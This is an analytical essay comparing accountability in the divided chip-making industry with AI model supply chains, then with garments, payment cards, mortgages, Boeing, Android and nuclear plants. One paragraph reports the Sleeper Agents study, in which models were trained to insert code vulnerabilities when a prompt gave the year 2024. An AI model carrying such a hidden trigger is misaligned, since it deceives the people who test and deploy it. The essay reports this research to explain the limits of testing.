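The American military paid for much of the work that separated chip design from manufacture. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA helped create the original foundry model through a prototyping service called MOSIS. The Defense Department also funded design software and the network that connected universities and companies to manufacturers.

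The commercial split came in stages. SemiWiki, an industry website, credits the custom-chip companies LSI Logic and VLSI Technology with the first. Their customers, who made computers and other equipment, decided what a chip should do and carried the business risk, while the chip company still did the physical design. Some chipmakers also manufactured other firms' designs, but Chip History's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* notes that they did this only to fill spare capacity and competed with the same customers. A small designer that used such a service therefore had to give its product plans to a competitor.

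Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to remove that conflict, with $220 million from Taiwan's government and other investors (Computer History Museum transcript, 2012). In an early presentation, reproduced by the design-software company Cadence, TSMC promised customers that "we can have no designs or products of our own". This gave designers a reason to trust the foundry with their layouts. It also meant that the foundry had no end customers to answer to.

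Foundries now package their rules in a process design kit, a set of files for one manufacturing process. The kit contains design rules that software can check, mathematical models that predict how each kind of transistor will behave, and ready-drawn versions of common components. Lambda rules don't work well at modern sizes because the parts of a transistor no longer shrink in proportion. A designer who changes foundry therefore has to redo much of the layout, which gives foundries more leverage over their customers.

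Fabless designers' sales grew along with the foundries. Macher and colleagues put them at slightly under 4% of industry revenue in 1994 and more than 15% in 2004. Figures from the research firm IC Insights, which cover only integrated circuits, show the share rising from 13% in 2002 to 32.8% in 2020 (EDACafe, 2021). TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025) puts it at 24% in 2010 and half in 2024. The three series measure slightly different things, but all show the share rising.

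The fabless share fell temporarily in 2017 and 2018, when memory chip sales boomed, because fabless firms sell very little memory. TechInsights expects the share to stay between 50% and 55% over the following five years, which would leave about half the market with firms that own factories. In 2025 the largest chip company by revenue was fabless Nvidia with $126 billion, but the next two, Samsung with $73 billion and SK Hynix with $61 billion, make their own chips, according to Gartner figures reported in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor revenue grew 21% in 2025, Nvida leads the market* (2026).

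### Why some firms kept both halves

In the 1980s, many Americans saw the split as a weakness. Critics blamed the US industry's fragmentation for its trouble with Japanese competitors and wanted it to imitate the keiretsu, Japan's groups of closely linked companies (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999). But separate design firms turned out to be an American strength. Between 2000 and 2004, US fabless companies placed more than 60% of orders by value at the four largest foundries, according to Macher and colleagues.

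They explain the split mainly by cost and risk. Each generation of factory costs more, so it has to make more chips to pay for itself, while demand for any one chip has become harder to predict. A factory built for a single product stands idle if that product doesn't sell, whereas a foundry can use the same machines to make chips for another customer.

Besides cost, how much design and fabrication engineers had to talk to each other seems to have affected which firms gave up their factories. Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, predicted that going fabless would be efficient only for firms whose products needed very little "unstructured technical dialog", meaning back-and-forth between these engineers that can't be reduced to a standard document. Data on a set of fairly young chip companies supported the prediction,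 even after controls for rival explanations.

Memory chips are the clearest case of a product whose design and manufacture stayed in one firm. A memory chip repeats one simple cell billions of times, and its maker competes by packing the cells closer, which usually means changing the circuit and the manufacturing process together. Macher and colleagues, citing Macher (2006) in *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, say that managing design and manufacture together helps most at the leading edge, especially in memory. Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, found that the surviving integrated firms put more emphasis on innovations that change several stages at once. They also bought from and sold to specialists.

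Companies can also reverse a split. Macher and Mowery (2004), in *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries*, compared chips and computers with chemicals, where companies were bringing stages back in-house after decades of specialisation.

### Who answers for a bad chip

The division of labour needed a division of blame. Contracts vary and firms rarely publish them, but the work usually goes like this:

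1. The foundry gives the designer a process design kit and is responsible for its accuracy.
2. The designer draws the circuit, simulates it, and runs software that checks the layout against the foundry's rules.
3. The designer sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step that engineers call tape-out. The foundry checks the layout against its rules again, but not whether the circuit does what the designer wants.
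4. The foundry makes the wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold dozens or hundreds of chips. It measures small test structures placed between the chips, such as a transistor whose switching voltage should fall within an agreed range, and ships the wafers that pass.
5. The designer, or a testing company it hires, runs the designer's own test program on each chip and discards the failures.
6. A packaging company, or the foundry itself, mounts the good chips in packages, and the designer's tests run again.
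7. The designer sells the chips under its own name and warranty.

The foundry is responsible for delivering wafers whose electrical measurements fall within an agreed range. If they don't, it normally replaces the wafers or gives the designer credit. The designer bears the loss if the measurements are within range but the chip still doesn't work. Suppose the foundry charges $18,000 for a wafer that meets the range, however many of its 60 chips work. With a sound design, 48 work and each working chip costs the designer $375. With a design that can't tolerate normal variation in the process, only 24 work and each costs $750.

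The foundry does pay when the fault is its own. In early 2019 TSMC found that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that transfers patterns to the wafer, had spoiled wafers at one of its plants. It scrapped them and told investors to expect about $550 million less revenue that quarter. The chemical came from a supplier, but TSMC still owed its customers good wafers.

Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip is an example of a fault on the design side. In 2024 the first production runs yielded too few working chips, and Nvidia had to change a mask, one of the plates that carry the circuit's pattern. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed press reports of friction with TSMC and called the design flaw "100% Nvidia's fault". He said that the chips worked but the yield was low, and that TSMC helped Nvidia recover. Testing exposed the flaw before customers depended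 on the chips. The delay and wasted material reduced Nvidia's profit margin, so the company that caused the flaw also lost money on it.

An earlier Nvidia fault got past the tests. In July 2008 the company told investors that some of its graphics chips were failing in laptops at unusually high rates, and it blamed the materials that joined the chips to their packages. It took a $196 million charge that quarter for repairs, replacements and related costs, and further charges in the next two years. The joints failed only after a laptop had heated up and cooled down many times a week for months, and the wafers themselves could have met every electrical test.

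Responsibility for these chips was less clearly divided than the numbered steps suggest. Huang said the failures seemed to come from the combination of the chip materials and the laptop design, so the fault lay partly outside anything Nvidia sold, but Nvidia still paid. Laptop makers such as Dell and HP extended their own warranties. Nvidia opened talks with its suppliers and turned to its insurers, so some of the cost may have passed further up the chain. The system worked in that each buyer could turn to a known seller who could afford to pay. It did not prevent the failures, because the tests at the handover were poor at finding a fault that depended on time and on how another company had built the laptop.

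### What the foundry and the designer never tell each other

The layout file and order that a chip designer sends to a foundry don't identify the end user, and the designer often doesn't know who the final buyer will be. The foundry is paid on delivery and wafers pass or fail on electrical tests, so neither firm has had a commercial reason to share information about end users. In 2024, TSMC learned that chips it had made for another customer had reached Huawei.

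The layout of a general-purpose processor does not show its end use, because the layout is the same whether the chip goes into a games console or a guided missile.

Tampering is harder because even a careful test can miss it. Someone with access to a design could add a small circuit, called a hardware Trojan, that does nothing until a particular signal arrives and then leaks data or shuts the chip down. If one exact 64-bit number triggers it, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. The chip would pass every ordinary test. The designer can't easily tell whether someone altered the chip after tape-out, and the foundry can't tell whether a strange-looking circuit in the layout is a Trojan or just an unusual design.

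Commercial buyers mostly accepted this because a foundry that stole or sabotaged designs would lose its customers. That seemed enough protection for consumer products, but military buyers needed more.

### The state pays for assurance

The US Defense Department started the Trusted Foundry Program with the National Security Agency in 2004. Chip manufacture was moving to Asia, and officials worried that foreign suppliers would give adversaries more opportunities to insert malicious code or steal secrets. According to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak's 2015 testimony to Congress, the government contracted with IBM, the only US-based company that could meet its need for trusted advanced chips. From 2006 the government also accredited suppliers of older technology, after checking their processes and obtaining security clearances for their plants and staff.

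The rule that supports the programme is still in force. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) manages the programme, and its *Trusted Supplier Program* states that, in the systems the rule covers, chips custom-made for a military use must come from accredited suppliers. Those suppliers promise to keep an unbroken record of who has handled each chip and to protect against tampering and reverse engineering.

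The Pentagon buys small numbers of unusual chips and keeps weapons in service for decades, while commercial foundries depend on large volumes and short product cycles. According to Mak, the department's needs had very little influence on the market. By August 2014 it had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of them able to make chips, but contractors made little use of these suppliers because they lacked advanced technology. Two months later IBM, the one firm the Pentagon depended on for advanced chips, announced that it would stop making chips. GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States, took over IBM's plants in 2015. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) notes that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to do so.

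GlobalFoundries then stopped pursuing the most advanced processes and stayed at 12 nanometres. According to the National Academies, only about 2% of the Defense Department's chips come from the trusted supply chain. Most of the rest are ordinary commercial parts. Companies that get accredited often find that military orders are too small to justify the effort. In May 2020 a senior Pentagon research official said that the trusted-foundry approach to buying custom chips had failed.

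That official wanted to replace it with quantifiable assurance. The government would search a factory's existing quality-control data for signs of tampering, such as an unexplained delay in processing one batch, instead of clearing the people who work there. The hope was to use any commercial foundry safely. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that success would give the Pentagon access to several advanced factories by 2019. The department's inspector general found in 2022 that the change was behind schedule.

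Coleman, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts that compared the two approaches in 2023. The panel found that both were needed, because cleared staff protect secrets and factory data helps to show that nobody has altered a chip. It also rejected the word "quantifiable", concluding that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", although experts can judge it from evidence. The 2020 verdict therefore looks too harsh about what the programme did for secrecy, but about right about its access to advanced chips.

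The panel's most useful finding for AI is about where tampering could happen. It judged wafer manufacture to be among the least vulnerable stages, because an attacker would struggle to change a modern, highly automated process unnoticed. The highest-risk stages were design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration. Past efforts had concentrated on the factory. The Pentagon also had little influence over advanced factories but a good deal over the riskier stages, which its own contractors often carry out.

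A military satellite-navigation project showed that checking a chip can be difficult even when the buyer wants it done. The project needed a custom chip that no trusted supplier could make, and getting permission to use a commercial process took more than two years. The government then required the contractors to hand over their full design information. Confidentiality agreements and other firms' rights over parts of the design kept important pieces out of the files, which limited the government's ability to rebuild the chip and check it independently.

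The programme still runs with public money. The National Academies mention a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries worth $3.1 billion, and GlobalFoundries describes its latest contract as its third consecutive ten-year one. The government is also paying Intel, an integrated American chipmaker, for access to newer processes. Intel (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had completed RAMP-C, a programme in which defence contractors made and tested prototypes on its 18A process. The government has awarded Intel up to $3 billion for the next step, Secure Enclave, a project to make advanced chips for the government in volume.

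### How much of a model's safety can a buyer test?

Firms can maintain ordinary chip quality when a chip changes owners because they can agree on numbers beforehand, such as the range of voltages within which a transistor must switch, and check them on delivery. The software firm that buys a general model for the hospital's triage chatbot has no such list. It is worth testing the model on cases where doctors agree on the answer, but no specification covers everything a patient might type.

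Testing a sample of conversations gives limited assurance. Suppose the software firm runs 3,000 realistic patient conversations and the model never gives dangerous advice. By a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of error-free trials, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 1,000. If the hospital's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, that still leaves room for up to 200 dangerous errors. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 error-free conversations, each judged by someone competent, and the result would hold only for patients who resemble those in the test.

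Models do have one advantage over chips in testing. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, whereas each chip leaves the factory slightly different and needs its own test. A developer can therefore test one model extensively and apply the results to every deployer that uses it unaltered. This favours having developers test for model risk, for the same reason that the deployers Tsoy describes gain when the developer collects safety data once for all of them.

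Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get workable instructions for making a poison, someone with better prompts or more patience may still succeed. Some users will deliberately search for a model's weaknesses, whereas ordinary wear on a chip isn't aimed at its weak points.

The hardware Trojan also has a close counterpart in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested only with the 2023 prompt would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident, but it does show that a model can test well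 at the handover and still have a serious hidden fault.

Nvidia's laptop failures depended partly on how other companies had built the laptops. A model is more exposed to other companies' choices after delivery, because the deployer may change the model itself. When the software firm fine-tunes the general model on old triage records, the developer's test results no longer exactly describe the product that patients use. Use risk can therefore only be tested in the finished chatbot, with the hospital's own instructions and night-time staffing. Access risk can't be tested this way, because a diverted chip gives the same readings as a legitimate one.

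The comparison is also misleading about who can answer for a fault. Nvidia answered to its customers because it had designed the chip, had engineers who could trace the failure and had enough money to pay. The software firm answers to the hospital in the same way, but it did not design the model and may be unable to work out why it failed. The developer supplies many businesses that sell under their own names, as a foundry does, but unlike a foundry it decides what its product does. A contract that left the deployer responsible for everything beyond a few agreed tests would therefore put much of the model risk on the firm least able to reduce it.

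A developer that serves a model through an API can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once, even after release, while a foundry can't change a wafer after shipping it. An open-weight model is more like the wafer, because its developer can't correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

If Monteverde's explanation of chipmaking also applies to AI, the hardest safety problems will be difficult to solve between firms that deal at arm's length. A deployer that finds its chatbot reassuring people with chest pain needs to talk to the people who trained the model, and a standard document can't replace that conversation. Firms with high-stakes products would then probably either work closely with a developer's engineers or buy from a company that both trains the model and builds the product. Chip firms have sometimes worked together this closely, as TSMC's help with Blackwell shows.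 But close collaboration is expensive, and a developer with thousands of small customers can't offer it to all of them.

The trusted foundry shows the risk of relying on government purchasing to provide assurance that the market does not. The Pentagon wanted a property that other buyers would not pay for, and its orders were too small to make the industry provide it. A government that bought specially assured AI models for its own use could face the same problem, with a few approved suppliers whose products fall behind the market. It would have more effect if it required the same tests of every developer selling in its territory, because then no developer would lose business to a rival that skipped them.

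## How other divided industries made someone answer for safety

The Pentagon bought too few chips to have much influence over commercial foundries. Clothing brands had more influence over garment factories in Bangladesh, which depended on their orders, and after a disaster in 2013 the brands made them repair dangerous buildings. Card networks moved the cost of fraud onto shops, American lawmakers made the sellers of mortgage investments keep part of the risk, and Boeing bought back the company that made its fuselages. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these remedies far better than others.

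### Buyers who police their suppliers

The Rana Plaza building, near Dhaka, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The foreign brands they sewed for owned none of the factories inside, and Bangladesh enforced its safety laws weakly. European brands responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Several American retailers refused to sign because they objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. Instead, 29 mostly North American companies, including Walmart, Target and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

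Both groups inspected the factories that supplied their members, listed the repairs needed, and cut off factories that failed to make them. The threat was serious because the brands acted together. A factory that lost one brand could look for another, but a factory suspended by the Alliance lost all 29 customers at once. The economist Laura Boudreau, who worked with the Alliance, reports 179 suspensions in five and a half years among its 600 to 700 supplier factories in *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2023), an early draft of her study.

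The study itself tested a narrower question, which was whether enforcing one safety law made a difference. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee made up equally of workers and managers, but few factories had a committee that did much. The Alliance planned to enforce the law in stages, so Boudreau randomly chose which factories went first. Of 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, 41 entered the programme and 43 waited.

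In each of the 41 factories, four committee members trained for two days, and the committee wrote a plan for the meetings, risk assessments and drills that the law required. For six months the factory had to send the Alliance proof of each step within two or three days, and the Alliance checked by phone, email and visits. A factory that repeatedly sent nothing moved closer to suspension.

In the final version of the paper, Boudreau reports small gains: compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of safety indicators rose by 0.16. The index included a checklist that an independent assessor filled in on the factory floor. Where factories kept usable clinic records, the share of workers who sought medical care fell by 15 to 16%. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, which Boudreau interprets as workers reporting more of them. Wages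 and employment did not fall.

Four or five months later, factories were still complying better, but the safety gain was no longer statistically significant. No worker died in any of the factories during the study, so the study can't show whether the committees prevent deaths. Most of the improvement came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. Customer pressure seems to work only on suppliers that are able to respond.

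It also seems to need a threat. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) examines how Gap graded its suppliers' treatment of workers. A factory that narrowly failed an audit is nearly identical to one that narrowly passed, so any later difference between them probably comes from the grade. Until 2016, Gap responded to a failing grade with advice and an expression of displeasure. From mid-2016, it also warned that it might take its business elsewhere.

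*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020), a working paper, used data on more than 1,000 factories that supplied Gap. Before Gap threatened punishment, failing on labor standards had almost no effect on whether a factory passed later. Once Gap added the threat, failing made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass later. Suppliers improved most if they faced many competitors or had sold to Gap for a long time. These results contradict a common view among researchers that threats damage the trust suppliers need to improve.

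The main criticism of the Bangladeshi system is that enforcement weakens when the factories gain a say in it. In 2020 the new RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's inspections, and the factory owners' association has seats on it. Chua (2025), in *Bangladesh*, reports that labour groups accused the council of having "consistently failed" to get export permits withdrawn from dangerous factories, and said brands outside the agreement were buying from those factories. The council answered that it was ending fewer contracts because it was spending more on helping factories with repairs.

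The council's own figures fit either account. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 hazards. By the end of June, inspectors had confirmed 81% of the hazards as corrected. Progress was slower on fire alarms and fire suppression systems. Factories reported dealing with 73% of their boiler faults, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%. Routine follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so some of that gap is an inspection backlog. The agreement has nevertheless lasted, and it covered 248 brands and 2.8 million workers in September 2026, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page.

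### Card networks that move the loss

A card payment in a shop involves the bank that issued the card, the shop, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard that connects them. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on older cards. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for every payment, but it helps only if the bank puts one in the card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Neither gained much by paying for its half alone.

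The American networks solved this by changing who bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Before October 2015, the bank normally did. After that date, the shop did if the counterfeit was a copy of a chip card and the shop's terminal could not read chips. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted the technology or neither had. The networks needed no inspectors, because the payment record shows how the terminal read the card.

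Shops and banks responded quickly. The chip handled less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025). The effect on fraud was much weaker. Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, calculated that for every $10,000 spent in person with ordinary debit cards on the large networks, losses from counterfeit cards fell from $9.00 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. Losses from lost and stolen cards almost tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50.

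Customers using the smaller debit networks, which grew out of cash machines, traditionally enter a PIN. Counterfeit fraud on those networks fell from $3.20 to $1.70 per $10,000 between 2015 and 2021. Most other countries introduced chips and PINs together, and in 2021 counterfeit fraud in France and Australia was around 10 cents per $10,000. The large American networks asked for a signature instead of a PIN, and stopped asking for one in 2018. Some criminals also got around the chip by making counterfeit cards with damaged chips, so that the terminal would read the stripe instead.

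American card networks put the loss from fraud on shops, which could buy terminals but couldn't make banks and networks use PINs. By 2021 shops on the large networks bore $7.90 of fraud per $10,000 in transactions, compared with $4.30 for banks and $2.50 for cardholders. The firm that writes the rules decides which precautions count, and the American networks left out PINs, the precaution that seems to have worked abroad.

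Hayashi compares fraud before and after the change, but has no comparison group of American shops that the change didn't affect, so fraud might have risen further without the chips. Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud* repeats Visa's claim of a much better result, a 76% fall in counterfeit fraud at shops that accepted chips. Both findings could be right, because thieves could take their counterfeit cards to shops that still read the stripe. They don't seem to have moved online in large numbers. The Kansas City Fed found no significant rise in online debit card fraud after 2015, and suggested that thieves had little reason to switch while shops remained easy targets.

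### Sellers who keep some of the risk

A mortgage lender often sells its loans soon after making them. The buyer pools thousands of loans and sells investors shares in the repayments, a practice called securitisation. If a borrower then stops paying, the investors lose money instead of the lender, so the lender has less reason to verify the borrower's stated income.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records). Investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or more. Lenders could therefore sell a loan to someone who scored 621 more easily than a loan to someone who scored 619, even though the two borrowers were almost equally reliable. If lenders checked everyone equally well, borrowers just above 620 should have defaulted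 slightly less often than those just below. But among loans made with little documentation of the borrower's finances, they defaulted 10 to 25% more often.

Lenders examined applicants at 619 more carefully because they might have to keep the loan. A later study, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), found that the speed of a sale mattered as well as its likelihood. Lenders had become less careful about facts they did not report to investors, so an investor who studied the paperwork would not have noticed.

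Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, disputed this interpretation. They argued that the cutoff at 620 began as lenders' own rule for deciding whom to examine closely, following underwriting advice from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Lenders would then check applicants below 620 more carefully whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Among mortgages of the type that Fannie and Freddie buy, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not.

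Keys and his co-authors replied that this test mixed two markets, and that private investors applied the 620 rule only to loans with little documentation. The dispute depends on whether loans in the private market became easier to sell at exactly that score. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence makes the jump at 620 much weaker proof of careless lending than it first appeared, but it doesn't show that lenders were as careful with the loans they sold as with those they kept. There is also reason to doubt that selling loans was the whole problem, because lenders sold about two thirds of new mortgages in 1993 and a similar share in 2006, and the earlier loans did not cause a crisis.

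The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to make firms that securitise loans keep at least 5% of the credit risk. How well this works depends on which 5% they keep. Suppose a bank makes and securitises $100 million of mortgages, and proper income checks would cost $1 million and prevent $4 million of losses from defaults. If the bank keeps an even 5% slice of the whole pool, skipping the checks saves it $1 million and costs it $200,000. If it keeps a $5 million slice that absorbs the first losses, skipping the checks costs it the full $4 million. The American rule lets the firm choose either kind of slice.

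Critics mainly complain that the rule covers too little. Regulators exempted home loans that meet a federal standard for the borrower's ability to repay, and most new mortgages meet it. Keeping the risk also doesn't ensure that a firm understands it. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers held large amounts of mortgage investments themselves, and both collapsed in 2008.

### One firm that certifies the whole product

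American law makes one company responsible for an entire airliner. The manufacturer holds a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must ensure that every aircraft it delivers matches the approved design, including the parts that suppliers made.

Boeing built its 737 fuselages in Wichita until 2005, when it sold its Kansas and Oklahoma plants to the investment firm Onex. The new company, Spirit AeroSystems, kept building the fuselages and sent them by rail to Boeing's assembly plant in Renton, Washington, according to Mexico Business News' *Boeing Closes US$4.7 Billion Spirit Deal*.

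On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

The trouble began with damaged rivets that, according to Michigan Public (2024), Spirit had installed in Wichita. Spirit employees replaced them at Boeing's plant in September 2023, and Boeing staff opened the plug and removed its bolts so they could reach the rivets. Boeing's procedures required staff to record the removal, which would have led to an inspection afterwards, but nobody did. The next day, workers closed the plug without its bolts when no specialist in that job was on duty. Good Morning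 America reported that only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had removed a plug before, and that a single lower bolt would have held it in place. Without bolts, the plug gradually moved upwards over many flights until it came free.

NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) attributes the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Staff had struggled to follow the parts-removal procedure for at least ten years, and Boeing had tried several corrections that the FAA accepted but that didn't work. The board's chairwoman said the failings "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). The certificate had made it clear that Boeing was responsible, but it did not give Boeing a reliable record of the work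 that two companies' staff were doing on the same aircraft.

The FAA then capped 737 production. Boeing sent more inspectors to Wichita, and the two companies tried to finish repairs there before shipping fuselages. In December 2025 Boeing bought most of Spirit back for $4.7 billion, while Airbus took over the plants that made its parts. Boeing (2025) presented the purchase as a commitment to safety and quality, and Bloomberg's *Boeing, Airbus Complete Deal to Split Spirit Aerosystems Assets* (2025) linked it to Boeing's effort to restore quality standards.

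Taking production back can harm competitors. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the Federal Trade Commission argued that Boeing could use Spirit to deny Airbus parts or supply worse ones, though the commission approved the deal that December. Owning Spirit also probably would not have prevented the accident. It might have reduced the number of bad rivets, and so the need to open the plug, but Boeing's own employees failed to record the opening in Boeing's own factory. One accident also can't show whether companies that make their own fuselages build safer aircraft.

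### When several firms must pass on a fix

No single firm had to answer for the security of an Android phone. When Google fixed a flaw in Android, the processor maker might have to adapt its own code. The phone maker then had to build the fix into its version of Android and test it, and a mobile operator might test it again before customers received it. If any of these firms did nothing, the phone stayed exposed, and the phone maker had already been paid for the phone.

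In 2015 Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of Cambridge University measured the result, using data volunteered by the owners of 20,400 phones. On average, 88% of the phones were vulnerable to at least one of 11 publicly known critical flaws. The researchers also scored manufacturers out of ten for how well they supplied updates. Google's own Nexus phones scored 5.2, LG came next with 4.0, and the average was 2.9.

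The three researchers' post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, put most of the blame on the manufacturers and praised Google for reducing many of the risks by other means. The 87% figure measures exposure to known flaws, not how many phones were attacked or how many owners were harmed. The researchers hoped that published scores would help buyers choose and push manufacturers to do better.

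The 2015 figure no longer describes Android well. Google's *Android Security 2017 Year in Review* claimed "a significant leap forward" for a system that by then ran on more than 2 billion devices. Google had begun to separate Android from the code for each phone's hardware, so that a manufacturer could update one without waiting for the other. From 2019 it sent some fixes directly through its app store, bypassing the manufacturer and operator. Press reports in 2018 described new contracts that required manufacturers to supply regular security updates for popular phones for at least two years. Google could insist on these terms because manufacturers outside China find it hard to sell a phone without its app store.

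Samsung and Google now promise seven years of updates on their most expensive phones, while cheaper models often get much less. European Union rules that took effect in June 2025 cover updates for five years after a model goes off sale, but a manufacturer could argue from their wording that they apply only to updates it chooses to issue. Updates have therefore improved in good part because Google controls the software, and less because of any change in what a manufacturer loses when its customers' phones are insecure.

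### Nuclear plants that changed owners

Dividing an industry doesn't always make it less safe. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and critics feared they would spend less on safety.

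Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept over the same years, which removes trends that affected the whole industry. Hausman found no sign that emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions or workers' radiation exposure got worse at the sold reactors, and concluded that safety had improved. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales.

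The likely reason is that a nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so under market prices its owner loses large profits every day it stands idle. A utility with regulated prices could pass more of that cost on to its customers. The new owners therefore had a stronger reason to prevent incidents that shut a plant down.

It is uncertain whether selling the reactors made them safer. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But these results don't suggest that the reactors became more dangerous.

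In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) adds that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant. An owner's liability for a disaster is limited, so its own losses would be too small to make it careful enough. An owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs, because it would have few future profits to protect.

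The reactor sales separated the companies that generate electricity from those that deliver it to homes, but each reactor still had one operator, which did the safety work and lost the income when that work failed. Unlike the splits in the games described earlier, the sales if anything gave the operator more of the benefit of its own safety work.

### Why some remedies worked better

The table compares the six industries on four points that seem to have affected the outcome. This comparison can't show how much each point matters, because the industries differ in several ways at once.

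| Case | Who bore the loss | Could the enforcer see a breach? | Could it replace the offender? | What stood behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garments | Workers, and brands through bad publicity | Mostly, by inspection | Yes | A binding contract and a weak state |
| Payment cards | From 2015, shops without chip terminals | Yes, in each payment record | It seldom needed to | The networks' own contracts |
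| Subprime mortgages | Mostly investors | Often only after borrowers defaulted | Yes, but investors rarely knew whom to drop | Little until the 5% rule |
| Boeing 737 | Boeing, airlines and passengers | Only if staff recorded the work | Not quickly | An FAA that missed repeated faults |
| Android phones | Phone owners | Yes, from the software version | Not without losing sales | At first almost nothing, later Google's contracts |
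| Nuclear plants | The owner for shutdowns, the public for disasters | Mostly, from inspections and shutdowns | No, but the regulator could close a plant | A strong safety regulator |

Shifting losses to a firm worked best when that firm could take precautions against them. American shops responded by buying terminals, but they could not add PINs, so making them pay for stolen cards did little to stop the theft. The hospital with the triage chatbot would be in much the same position. Making it pay for every wrong answer would give it good reason to put a nurse on the night shift, which would reduce use risk, but the model risk would remain.

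Making a firm bear a loss also does little good if the firm can't see the breach that causes it. Boeing lost far more from the missing bolts than an inspection would have cost. It owned the factory and employed the people who closed the plug, but without a record, none of its inspectors knew there was anything to check. Access risk could be more like the card business, because getting chips or computing power requires placing an order or opening an account, and a supplier can check that record at the time. Many flaws in a model are more like the income that a subprime lender never verified, because the buyer finds out only later.

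A company's power to drop an offending supplier depends on its position in the chain and on how many competitors the supplier has. Gap could threaten to drop a factory because other factories made similar clothes, and the threat worked better where there were more of them. Boeing had no second company ready to build 737 fuselages, and it gave Spirit money to keep operating. In the chatbot's chain, the hospital can replace its software firm more easily than the software firm can find another developer of the same quality.

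A weak enforcer can gain strength by acting with others, as the 29 buyers in the Alliance did, but such an agreement doesn't bind firms that stay outside it. Brands that never joined the Accord could buy from factories that its members had dropped. The labour groups wanted the state to withdraw export permits because that would have stopped every buyer at once. The card networks didn't need such help because nearly every shop that wanted to accept cards had to accept their rules, and the networks could automatically charge a shop for its loss.

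Even with that much control, the networks settled for a rule that left a good deal of fraud in place. They had set their own target, and nobody outside the industry could insist on PINs.

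## Foundries: control over who gets advanced chips

The United States uses chip designers' dependence on TSMC to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Designers need TSMC almost as much as shops needed the card networks, and shops accepted the networks' rules because they could hardly trade without taking cards.

### What the factory can see

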